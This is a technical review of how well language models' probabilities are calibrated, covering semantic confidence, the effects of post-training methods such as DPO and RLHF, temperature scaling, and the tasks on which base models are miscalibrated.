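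Semantic confidence applies only to the model's most common answer. Suppose a model splits its answers 70% to 30% between two meanings, and each is right as often as its share implies. The more common answer is right 70% of the time. An answer drawn at random is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, because it is sometimes the less common one. A user who applies the semantic confidence to a single sampled answer would therefore expect too few errors.

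### The theorem about groupings

Base models never train on groups of answers with the same meaning, so it is not obvious why their semantic confidence should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on their theorem that a model is calibrated over any given grouping of answers exactly when it is locally loss-optimal, meaning that no adjustment of a matching kind would lower its loss.

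The matching adjustments multiply the probability of every string in the top group by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The factor may depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else about the question. Kalai and colleagues apply the same rescaling to strings above a threshold, and their algebra also works here. If the model has confidence c on a set of questions and its top group is right on a share q of them, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is c − q. If c and q differ, a factor slightly above or below 1 lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and no factor lowers the loss because it is convex in ln s. Applying this argument at every level of confidence proves the full theorem.

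For example, suppose a model's top answers are right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.75. The best factor is then 0.5, which lowers the confidence to 0.60. In the Paris example, the probabilities of the three wordings fall from 0.50, 0.15 and 0.10 to 0.40, 0.12 and 0.08. Their ratios stay the same, and the loss falls by 0.054 nats per answer.

The proof doesn't require the answers in a group to share a meaning. It would work equally well if we grouped answers by first letter or number of words. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict which kinds of confidence will be calibrated in a real model. That depends on which adjustments training has already made.

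### Which steps have proofs?

Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a base model will be calibrated over a grouping of answers if it can predict which group its answer will fall into. Only the last of the argument's three steps has a full proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model that can foresee the group of its own answer can easily learn the matching adjustments | Conjecture. They prove that a small circuit could compute the adjustments. |
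| Base training makes every improvement that is easy to learn | Conjecture. Earlier work proves a related result about slightly larger networks. |
| If no matching adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated over the grouping | Proved, as is the converse. |

Foresight matters because a language model can only change its answers one token at a time. Let g(t) be the probability that an answer starting with token t ends up in the top group. To multiply the whole group's probability by s, the model has to change the probability of the first token to

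p′(t) ∝ p(t) · (1 + (s − 1) g(t)).

In the Paris example, with s = 0.5, the first token might change as follows:

| First token | Original probability | Chance that the answer will be Paris | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 100% | 0.40 |
| It | 0.20 | 75% | 0.20 |
| The | 0.20 | 50% | 0.24 |
| Lyon | 0.10 | 0% | 0.16 |

To make this change, the model needs an estimate, before its first word, of how likely each opening is to lead to Paris, but it doesn't need information about whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the remaining arithmetic is simple if the model has the values of g at every token. Their proof doesn't show that training would find the adjustment, because a network may be able to compute something it can't learn.

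The argument also covers only the confidence in the top answer. Calibrating the probability of every possible meaning would require many more kinds of adjustments, which Nakkiran and colleagues consider too numerous to learn from limited data. If a model's second choice has a share of 20%, their theory gives no reason to expect it to be right 20% of the time.

### Results for short answers and full sentences

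The tests in which Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly all of 28 base models well calibrated, whatever their size, were part of more than 650 evaluations that also covered post-trained models. They used four datasets:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level math problems
- TriviaQA
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models

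The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the math problems only, after a chain of thought. Some models, particularly Qwen models, reasoned in writing even when the examples in the prompt showed only short answers, and the researchers excluded those responses. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

Base models were well calibrated with both short answers and full sentences. The full sentences are the stronger test of whether wording matters, because Nakkiran and colleagues varied the structure of the example sentences so that models would phrase the same answer in many ways. This should make any particular string much less probable, but the semantic confidence remained calibrated, so a base model can be calibrated about the meaning of its answer even when it is very uncertain about the wording.

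The measurements depend on Qwen3-14B grouping the answers correctly. If it separates two wordings of the same answer, the tested model looks less confident than it is, and if it merges two different answers, the tested model can look more confident than it is. The math results with short answers don't have this weakness, because a program can compare numbers directly. Base models were well calibrated on those problems too.

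### Underconfidence with a chain of thought

The same base models were calibrated on both math datasets when they had to answer at once, but poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first. Math itself therefore can't be the cause of the poor calibration.

The models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 final answers was almost always right, but its share was often well below 100%. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every problem, and its wrong answers are scattered over many numbers. The right answer will almost always be the most common, so accuracy is close to 100% while semantic confidence is only 60%, which is the right confidence for one sampled answer but too low for the most common answer.

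Random slips are one plausible source of the scattered wrong answers. If each token of a 100-token solution has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that makes the final answer wrong, only about 61% of solutions will be right. Different slips will usually lead to different numbers, so few of the wrong answers will match.

Correcting this underconfidence would lower the training loss. On problems where the model's most common answer is always right, raising its confidence from 60% to 100% would reduce the loss by −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats per problem. Over a solution of 100 tokens, this is about 0.005 nats per token, several times the largest reduction from recalibrating Pythia's next-token probabilities on ordinary text.

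However, the model would have to start this correction before it knows its final answer. Chain of thought improves accuracy by letting a model work out answers it couldn't give immediately, and Nakkiran and colleagues point out that this also prevents the correction. Their theory doesn't predict whether the model will be underconfident or overconfident.

### Can a model foresee its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the role of foresight more directly by training a small adapter on each base model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. At their chosen rank of 8, the two thin matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contain only 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original. If such a small addition can predict the model's answers, the information must already be easy to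 extract from the model.

For each GSM8K question, the researchers sampled 50 responses from the original model and kept only the final answers. They then trained the adapter to give these answers directly, without writing out any reasoning, even where the original model had used a chain of thought. The adapter learned to match the model's answers, whether right or wrong, so the test requires no answer key.

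They measured the adapter's error on 2,000 questions held out of its training. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the adapter's prediction, which equals the adapter's log loss minus the entropy of the model's answers. For example, suppose a model answers "72" in 60% of its responses and "70" in 40%. The entropy of its answers is then 0.67 nats. An adapter that gives each answer 50% has a log loss of 0.69 nats, so its error is 0.02 nats. An adapter that gives each of the two answers 10% and spreads the rest over other numbers has a log loss of 2.30 nats and an error of 1.63 nats.

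The test covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles. Models were well calibrated when the adapter could predict their answers well. The adapter's error was high and calibration was poor when models used a chain of thought and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

This agrees with the theory, but the 15 results come from one model family and one dataset. Five of them involve a chain of thought, which also makes responses longer and usually more accurate, so the correlation can't show that a lack of foresight caused the miscalibration. The smallest model is more informative because it lost both foresight and calibration without a chain of thought, but it is a single case. A stronger test would keep the answer style fixed and vary the number of reasoning steps a problem requires. If the theory is right, calibration should get worse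 once the adapter can no longer predict the answers.

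## What do comparisons before and after post-training show?

Post-training usually makes a language model overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Adjusting the temperature partly corrects this, so the probabilities still contain information about which answers are right. The overconfidence comes mainly from the changed weights, not from the chat format. Preference training seems to harm calibration more than training on example answers, which sometimes doesn't harm it at all.

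### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which shows reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI sorted each model's probabilities for options A to D on every question into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's points clearly depart from it.

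A loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's collection of exams.

In the plots' caption and the surrounding text, OpenAI doesn't say which MMLU questions it used or how many, whether the prompts contained solved examples, or whether it renormalised the probabilities over the four letters. It also doesn't say whether the post-trained model received the questions in a chat format. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, so outsiders can't tell which stage of post-training caused the change. Most of the plotted probabilities are low, as in Kadavath and colleagues' diagrams.

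*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a more favourable result on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while similarly confident answers from GPT-3.5 were right 55% of the time. If this was the post-trained GPT-4, the version OpenAI offered to the public, it was only slightly overconfident in its most confident answers on these questions.

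### Llama before and after post-training

Open models allow a more detailed comparison. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tested Llama and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters against two post-trained families, Vicuna (based on Llama) and Llama-2-Chat. They turned seven tasks into lettered questions:

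- MMLU
- HellaSwag and OpenbookQA, which test common sense and elementary science
- TruthfulQA
- LogiQA
- CivilComments, which asks whether a comment is toxic
- IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive

Every post-trained model had a higher average ECE across the tasks than its base version. In larger models, the difference in accuracy between the two versions shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained. He et al. show these averages only in graphs, but they give numbers for Llama-2-Chat 70B on each of the 57 MMLU subjects. Its ECE ranges from 0.05 in high-school government to 0.37 in moral scenarios, with a mean of 0.17.

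To explain the change, they split the probability of a letter into two factors:

P(letter) = P(the response starts with a letter) × P(this letter, if it starts with one).

The invented numbers below show how each factor can affect calibration. Suppose answers like this one are right 70% of the time.

| Model | Starts with a letter | A, if a letter | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
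| Base, five examples | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Post-trained | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

He and colleagues found this pattern on MMLU. Without examples, the base models put little probability on the letters as a group and were underconfident. With five examples, the probability moved onto the letters and the models were well calibrated. The post-trained models already tended to answer with a letter, but they put too much probability on one letter, and examples hardly changed that. This concentration of probability fits the lower entropy that Cao and colleagues measured after instruction tuning.

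The base models look underconfident partly because He and colleagues did not renormalise over the letters. When they ended the prompt with an opening bracket, so that the next token was almost certain to be a letter, the difference between zero and five examples became much smaller. Renormalising should have a similar effect, but it would not help the post-trained models, whose error lies in the second factor. On a few tasks, the base model without examples was so underconfident that the post-trained version had the lower ECE.

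### How much can a temperature repair?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of their models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

At that temperature, option probabilities of 0.94, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.62, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.10. The rescaling keeps the options in the same order, so it can help only if the model's choices are still reasonable and its probabilities are too extreme.

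A low ECE after this repair doesn't prove that the model's confidence is informative, so discrimination has to be checked too. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured both for five open models, most or all of them post-trained. Average AUROC over seven tasks ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, and average ECE from 0.11 to 0.26. The models' confidence was often far too high or too low, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

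A simplified calculation suggests why reinforcement learning might have roughly the same effect as a low temperature. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best response to this trade-off is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(expected reward/β) and rescale. Suppose a calibrated model gives probabilities q and 1 − q to two answers, and a right answer earns one point. The expected rewards are then q and 1 − q, and the logarithm of the odds becomes

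ln(q/(1 − q)) + (2q − 1)/β.

When q is not too far from 0.5, 2q − 1 is about half of ln(q/(1 − q)), so training multiplies the log odds by about 1 + 1/(2β). A temperature equal to that factor reverses the change. For β = 1/3, the temperature is 2.5.

| Confidence before training | After training | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 91% |

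The repair works well except at high confidence. Real RLHF rewards whole responses to all kinds of requests, so the calculation only shows that fairly uniform sharpening is a natural result of this kind of training.

In practice, the amount of sharpening varies by subject. He et al. applied the same temperature of 2.5 to Llama-2-Chat 70B. Its mean ECE over the MMLU subjects fell from 0.17 to 0.11, but ECE rose in 15 of the 57 subjects. In professional law it fell from 0.31 to 0.08, whereas in jurisprudence, where the model had been fairly well calibrated, it rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Many subjects have only about 100 test questions, so chance accounts for some of the remaining error.

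They also looked for the temperature that would bring the post-trained model's probabilities closest to those of its base version on each task.

| Task | Temperature |
|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 1.25 |
| HellaSwag | 1.29 |
| IMDB | 1.33 |
| MMLU | 2.27 |
| LogiQA | 2.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.05 |
| CivilComments | 3.62 |

The temperature for MMLU is close to 2.5, but the others vary widely. On a task with two options, such as IMDB or CivilComments, a confidence of 95% would fall to 90% with IMDB's temperature and to 69% with CivilComments' temperature. A single temperature may have worked for Kadavath and colleagues because post-training had sharpened their model to a similar degree on all three evaluations.

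Temperature scaling also can't correct probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, because it leaves them unchanged. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Rounding may explain some of these values, but someone who sees only the returned probabilities can't recover the differences in confidence between those answers.

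### Example answers and preferences

Post-training on example answers normally uses log loss, so according to the argument from local loss optimality, it should harm calibration less than training on preferences does. Mistral 7B can be used to test this, because versions of it exist from before post-training, after training on example answers, and after a further stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better.

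Nakkiran et al. measured the semantic confidence of all three versions and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained only on example answers were better calibrated. He et al. found the same pattern with letter probabilities on MMLU, using closely related versions. Confidence did not change during training on example answers and rose sharply during DPO. The result is more convincing because two very different measures agree, but it comes from a single base model. In both comparisons, DPO also followed training on example answers, so neither shows what DPO would do if applied directly to a base model.

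DPO does use a kind of log loss, but it applies the loss to predictions about preferences. For each pair, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln R),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β is a constant, and R is the factor by which training has raised the odds of the better response relative to the worse one. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when σ(β ln R) = 0.6, which for β = 0.1 means R = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. If the model originally gave A 60% and B 40%, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to about 87, or a probability of 99%. The model then predicts people's preferences with perfect calibration, but it is severely overconfident in the answer itself. Xie and colleagues likewise attribute DPO's overconfidence to its focus on relative preferences.

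However, training with log loss on example answers does not guarantee calibration on other questions. He et al. also tracked a version of Llama 7B through post-training, and its confidence rose both during training on example answers and during the reinforcement learning that followed. Zhu et al. identified instruction tuning as a main cause of miscalibration.

An experiment by He and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They trained Llama 7B on an artificial task in which the model had to pick the option that matched a word named in the question. When they computed the log loss only on the opening bracket of the answer, the model's calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model given five examples in its prompt. When they computed it on the answer's letter, accuracy on the artificial task rose from the base model's 70% to 100%, and the model became overconfident on MMLU.

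Near-certainty was justified on the artificial task, where it reduced log loss. The model then became nearly certain on other questions too, including ones it could not answer reliably. The argument from local loss optimality implies calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and post-training data may contain few hard exam questions.

With DPO, the effect on calibration also depended on how the two answers in each pair differed. Pairs with different letters caused the worst overconfidence of all. Pairs with the same letter in two formats, such as "(A)" and "It's (A)", preserved calibration on MMLU, and the model still reached 96% on the artificial task. Preference training therefore need not damage calibration if it changes only how the model phrases its answers. As He and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how developers could separate phrasing from the choice of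 answer in ordinary conversations.

Xie and colleagues compared the training methods on the same data. They started from a post-trained Qwen3 4B and trained it for 1,600 more steps on example answers, with DPO, or with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
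| Example answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Training on example answers nearly eliminated the miscalibration. This agrees with the theory, because all seven test tasks were also in the training data. The result is weaker evidence about tasks outside the training data, where the experiment with Llama 7B found the opposite effect.

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both methods lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning and was overconfident, so the experiment can't show how either method affects a calibrated model. Part of the fall in ECE follows from better accuracy. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8, about what we would expect if confidence had not changed.

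### Is the chat format to blame?

Evaluators often test a post-trained model in its chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, and test the base model on plain text, so a difference in calibration could come from the prompt rather than from post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these two explanations by also giving their six post-trained models the plain prompt used for the base versions. All values below are ECE on MMLU, except those in the last column.

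| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Error rate in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

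After post-training, average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the plain prompt and to 0.220 with the chat format. The changed weights thus account for about five sixths of the increase seen with the chat format. The chat format raised ECE in all six models, but by only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B, and the differences for individual models are uncertain because there were few questions. Similarly, He et al. (2023) found that, with solved examples in the prompt, their post-trained models had about the same ECE on MMLU with and without a conversational format.

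The error rate in the last column is the highest ECE that overconfidence can produce, which a model reaches when it is 100% confident in every answer. The Gemma models are practically at this limit, so their letter probabilities are almost no help in identifying doubtful answers. (Gemma 3 4B is slightly above the limit, which must reflect an inconsistency in the published figures.) The Qwen models are at 80% to 90% of the limit, and both Llama models are at a little over half.

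Larger models therefore look better calibrated after post-training mostly because they make fewer mistakes. Measured against the limit, the two sizes in each family are similar, but the families differ a lot. This suggests that the developer's post-training method matters more than model size. Xie and colleagues' results also suggest this, since GLM-4 9B had an average ECE of only 0.04 on their four classification tasks, compared with 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B. If they tested the chat version of GLM-4, post-training does not always produce severe overconfidence.

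The chat format has a clearer effect when a model judges a proposed answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 0.098 higher. Presenting a model's answer as the user's can therefore make the model's judgment of it better calibrated.

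### Base models as a reference

If post-training mainly sharpens the probabilities, the base model's probabilities can be used to correct them without an answer key. He et al. did this by fitting a temperature that made Llama-2-Chat 70B's probabilities resemble those of its base version, using only five questions per task. Of the methods they tried, only this one improved calibration on all seven tasks. It reduced the mean ECE on the MMLU subjects to 0.10, slightly lower than a fixed temperature of 2.5 did.

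The reference model can come from a different developer. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used Google's base model Gemma 3 12B to correct DeepSeek-V3 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The base model's ECE was 0.044, and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.067 after the correction. Kong and colleagues also used base models to correct post-trained ones. Their three base models had ECEs of 0.021, 0.031 and 0.053 on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, and the correction improved the post-trained models' calibration under every binning method they tried.

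These methods work only as well as the base model is calibrated on the task, because they would carry over any calibration errors it has.

### Frontier models since GPT-4

No laboratory appears to have published a similar pair of plots for a frontier model since GPT-4. Papers from 2025 and 2026, including those by Nakkiran and colleagues and by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, still cite OpenAI's 2023 report as evidence that post-training harms calibration. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, used the GPT-4 plots in 2025 instead of plots for a newer model.

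Outside researchers can't fill this gap without access to the base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but only after post-training. GPT-5.2's P(True) was 8 percentage points higher when an answer was presented as its own than when it was presented as the user's, about half the average difference in the open models.

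## On which tasks are base models badly calibrated?

Base models are badly calibrated on exam questions that offer "none of the above" and on predictions about individual people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. They may also give the wrong probabilities when the prompt states the chances, but the published measurements overstate this error. In all these tests the answer is a single token, so the length and wording of answers can't be causing the miscalibration. Written reasoning can't be the cause either, although it makes base models underconfident on math problems.

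A more likely cause is that these questions differ from the training text. The argument from local loss optimality doesn't cover such questions, so the failures may not count against it. But this defence is convincing only if we can identify the exceptions before seeing the results.

### An option that may rarely be right

Kadavath and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration on MMLU got worse when they replaced option D with "none of the above". The new option was right whenever the original D had been, or about a quarter of the time if right answers are spread evenly over the letters. The change can spoil questions that don't have a unique right answer, but they considered it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU. Their reliability diagrams for option D alone show that the models were strongly biased against using the new option.

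One possible cause is that exam writers often include "none of the above" but seldom make it the right answer. Suppose it is right on 25% of questions in the altered test but only 5% in the training text, and that the evidence in a question is nine times as likely if the right answer is missing as if it is present. The correct odds for "none of the above" on the altered test are then 9 to 3, a probability of 75%. A model that learned the 5% rate would put the odds at 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. It would be calibrated on ordinary exams but severely underconfident about this option on the altered test. Nobody appears to have counted how often the option is right in a training corpus.

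Kadavath and colleagues were surprised that neither five nor 20 solved examples fixed the problem. They took the examples from the test itself, so a prompt with 20 altered questions would contain about five on which "none of the above" was right, which should correct such a mistake. By contrast, 20 examples greatly improved the calibration of P(True), where the model also had to learn how often a particular answer was right.

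The model may also be unable to detect when the right answer is missing, because it has to reject three options instead of finding the best of four. This could explain the loss of accuracy but not the poor calibration, so the bias against the option is still only partly explained. A model that couldn't detect a missing answer at all would still be calibrated on this option if it always gave it 25%.

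### Chances stated in the prompt

Suppose a bag contains three red marbles and one blue one, and a story says that Jane picked a marble at random and saw that its color was. The chance of "red" is 75%, and no amount of knowledge would improve on that forecast. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering and colleagues tested whether models give such probabilities. They used eight open models with 7 billion parameters or more, each in a base and a post-trained version, on three tasks:

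- random picks from objects of two colors, such as marbles or shirts
- word problems, such as which of two kinds of tree lightning struck
- draws of a whole number from a short interval in which every number is equally likely

Their main measure is the distance between the true probabilities and the model's, calculated without renormalising over the valid answers. They call it the Wasserstein distance, but in their worked examples it equals the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. They also compared the entropy of the model's probabilities with the true entropy, and their examples show that they renormalised for this comparison. Four invented models show how the two measures work on the bag of marbles.

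| Model | Red | Blue | Distance | Entropy minus true entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct ratio, little probability on colors | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Always red | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | −0.81 |
| Colors swapped | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0 |

The model that always answers "red" scores better on distance than the model with the correct ratio, because the latter gives 60% of its probability to other continuations. The model that swaps the colors scores perfectly on entropy. So neither measure alone can show whether a model uses the numbers correctly.

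The next table gives the range over the eight models.

| Task | Version | Probability on valid answers | Distance | Entropy minus true entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | Base | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Colors | Post-trained | 0.54 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 0.55 | −0.67 to −0.11 |
| Word problems | Base | 0.42 to 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.57 | −0.17 to −0.07 |
| Word problems | Post-trained | 0.69 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.60 | −0.65 to −0.24 |
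| Whole numbers | Base | 0.82 to 0.96 | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Whole numbers | Post-trained | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.71 | −1.59 to 0.05 |

On colors, the post-trained models mostly have smaller distances than the base models, but much of the base models' distance comes from probability on words other than the two valid colors. If two valid answers receive a total probability of m, the distance is at least (1 − m)/√2, however well the model divides m between them. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the two colors a total of 0.38 on average, so its average distance, which was 0.55, could not have been below 0.44.

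The base models compare better on entropy. Their probabilities were about as spread out as the numbers in the prompt implied, while the post-trained models concentrated theirs on one answer. Given 51 purple and 98 white marbles, for example, the post-trained GPT-4o mini gave "purple" a probability of 99.8%, when the correct value was 34%. The base models concentrated their probabilities much less, even though only the post-trained models had instructions to produce calibrated ones.

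The whole-number task gives the fairest comparison of base and post-trained models, because both put most of their probability on valid answers. All eight base models had smaller distances than their post-trained versions. On average, the base models gave their most likely number 28%, close to the ideal of 23%, while the post-trained models gave theirs 66%. But this task only requires a model to spread its probability evenly, so it doesn't show that a base model would make "red" three times as likely as "blue" for a draw from three red marbles and one blue. Lovering and colleagues don't report the renormalised distances that would settle this.

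The same problem affects the finding that base models do worse when the two numbers differ more in frequency in ordinary text. Small numbers are more common than large ones, so a big difference in frequency often means a big difference in size. If a base model puts 38% of its probability on the colors and divides it in the correct ratio, its distance is 0.44 for equal numbers of marbles and 0.56 for a ratio of 9 to 1. So the correlation could arise even if frequency had no effect on how the model divides its probability.

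### What would the training text teach about marbles?

A base model learns to predict which color writers say was drawn from a bag of marbles, and their reports may not match the actual odds. If blue is the rarer color but writers report it 40% of the time because it makes a better story, a model that gives "blue" a probability of 40% matches the text exactly but is miscalibrated about the draw. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, likewise point out that predicting observed text does not train a model to match a distribution that someone requests.

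They also ran an experiment that bears on this explanation. They wrote prompts asking for one random number from a described distribution, drew answers from that distribution with a computer, and trained models to predict the answers with ordinary log loss. In a variant, they trained models directly on the target probabilities. Both methods reduced the distance between the models' samples and the requested distributions by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 families of distributions absent from the training. The training also made some models worse at arithmetic. Log loss can therefore teach a model to match stated chances if the training text contains outcomes in the right proportions.

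All 12 models in this experiment were post-trained, and Baldelli and colleagues use "base" to mean the assistant before their extra training. Other recent tests of requested randomness also provide little evidence about base models. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), Zhao, Du and Wang tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When they requested each of 1,000 samples separately, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. When a model produced all 1,000 samples in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models convert distributions much more reliably than they sample from them directly.

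Passing or failing such a test is a crude measure of calibration. With 1,000 coin flips, a standard test would usually reject a model that gives heads a probability of 54%, though a four-point error is small by the standards of most calibration research. There appears to be no comparison from 2026 of base and post-trained models on this task.

### Predictions about individual people

Some questions have a definite answer that even the best forecaster would often be unsure of, given the information available. For example, two people of the same age, education and occupation can have different incomes. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner built five such tasks from US census surveys in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024). Each prompt describes a person and asks a question with two lettered answers, without giving solved examples. Cruz et al. rescaled the probabilities of the two letters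 to sum to 1, repeated the question with the answers in the other order, and averaged the results.

The five questions concern a person's income, employment, recent change of address, travel time to work and public health coverage. The table gives the ECE of the eight base models. This ECE compares the probability a model gives to one fixed outcome, such as a high income, with how often that outcome occurred. It doesn't use the model's confidence in its top answer.

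| Base model | Income | Employment | Address change | Travel time | Public coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
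| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Average of post-trained versions | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The base models were poorly calibrated, and post-training raised the ECE in 29 of the 40 combinations of model and task. About 37% of the people in the income data earned more than $50,000, so a forecaster who said 50% for everyone would have an ECE of 0.13, and every base model did worse. The test had 160,000 people, so chance can't explain the errors.

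The base models still distinguished between people with high and low incomes. Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.86. XGBoost, a standard statistical method trained on 1.5 million census records, had an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.00.

Probabilities that stay too close to 50% could produce this combination. Suppose half of the people have a 60% chance of a high income and the other half 14%, which averages 37%. A model that gives the two groups 55% and 50% ranks them correctly, but its ECE is

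0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.205.

The base models' probabilities did stay close to 50%. Cruz and colleagues varied how much information about each person they gave Mixtral 8x7B, starting with only place of birth and race. The standard deviation of the base model's probabilities was between 0.02 and 0.06. The post-trained version's was between 0.16 and 0.41, because it often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of the probabilities equals the variance of the outcome minus the Brier score. For XGBoost with all ten facts about each person, this gives 0.37 × 0.63 − 0.13 = 0.10, or a standard deviation of about 0.32.

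Cruz and colleagues' results for base models are more mixed than their abstract, which says that these models consistently overestimate uncertainty. On income, Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points, but Llama 3 8B was overconfident by at least 12. It chose the right answer only 38% of the time, and confidence in the more likely of two answers is at least 50%. The same reasoning shows that both Gemma base models were overconfident. These models gave too many people a more than 50% chance of having a high income, when only 37% had one, so their probabilities were too high as well as too close together.

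Averaging over the two orders of the answers may have added to the problem. Suppose a model would give a high income a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, if it had no bias towards either letter, but a bias towards A multiplies the odds of whichever answer has that letter by 9. The model then gives a high income 97% when it is answer A and 31% when it is answer B, for an average of 64%. Averaging stops the bias from favouring either answer but moves the probability towards 50%. Adding solved examples might reduce the bias, but Cruz and colleagues didn't test this.

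Calibration can also differ between groups. The post-trained Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people a probability of high income that was on average 17 percentage points lower than it gave Asian people with the same true chance. Some base models gave Black people higher probabilities than Asian people instead. Forecasts that look calibrated for the whole population could still be unfair to both groups.

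### Questions that invite a false answer

Base models seem likely to be badly calibrated on TruthfulQA, because many texts repeat the misconceptions it asks about. The argument by Nakkiran and colleagues also applies only to questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training data, and questions selected for their misleading answers don't obviously do so.

Choosing test questions for their difficulty can by itself make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 70% to each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A test writer then keeps all 300 questions it got wrong and only half of the others. The model is right on 350 of these 650 questions, or 54%, but its confidence is still 70%.

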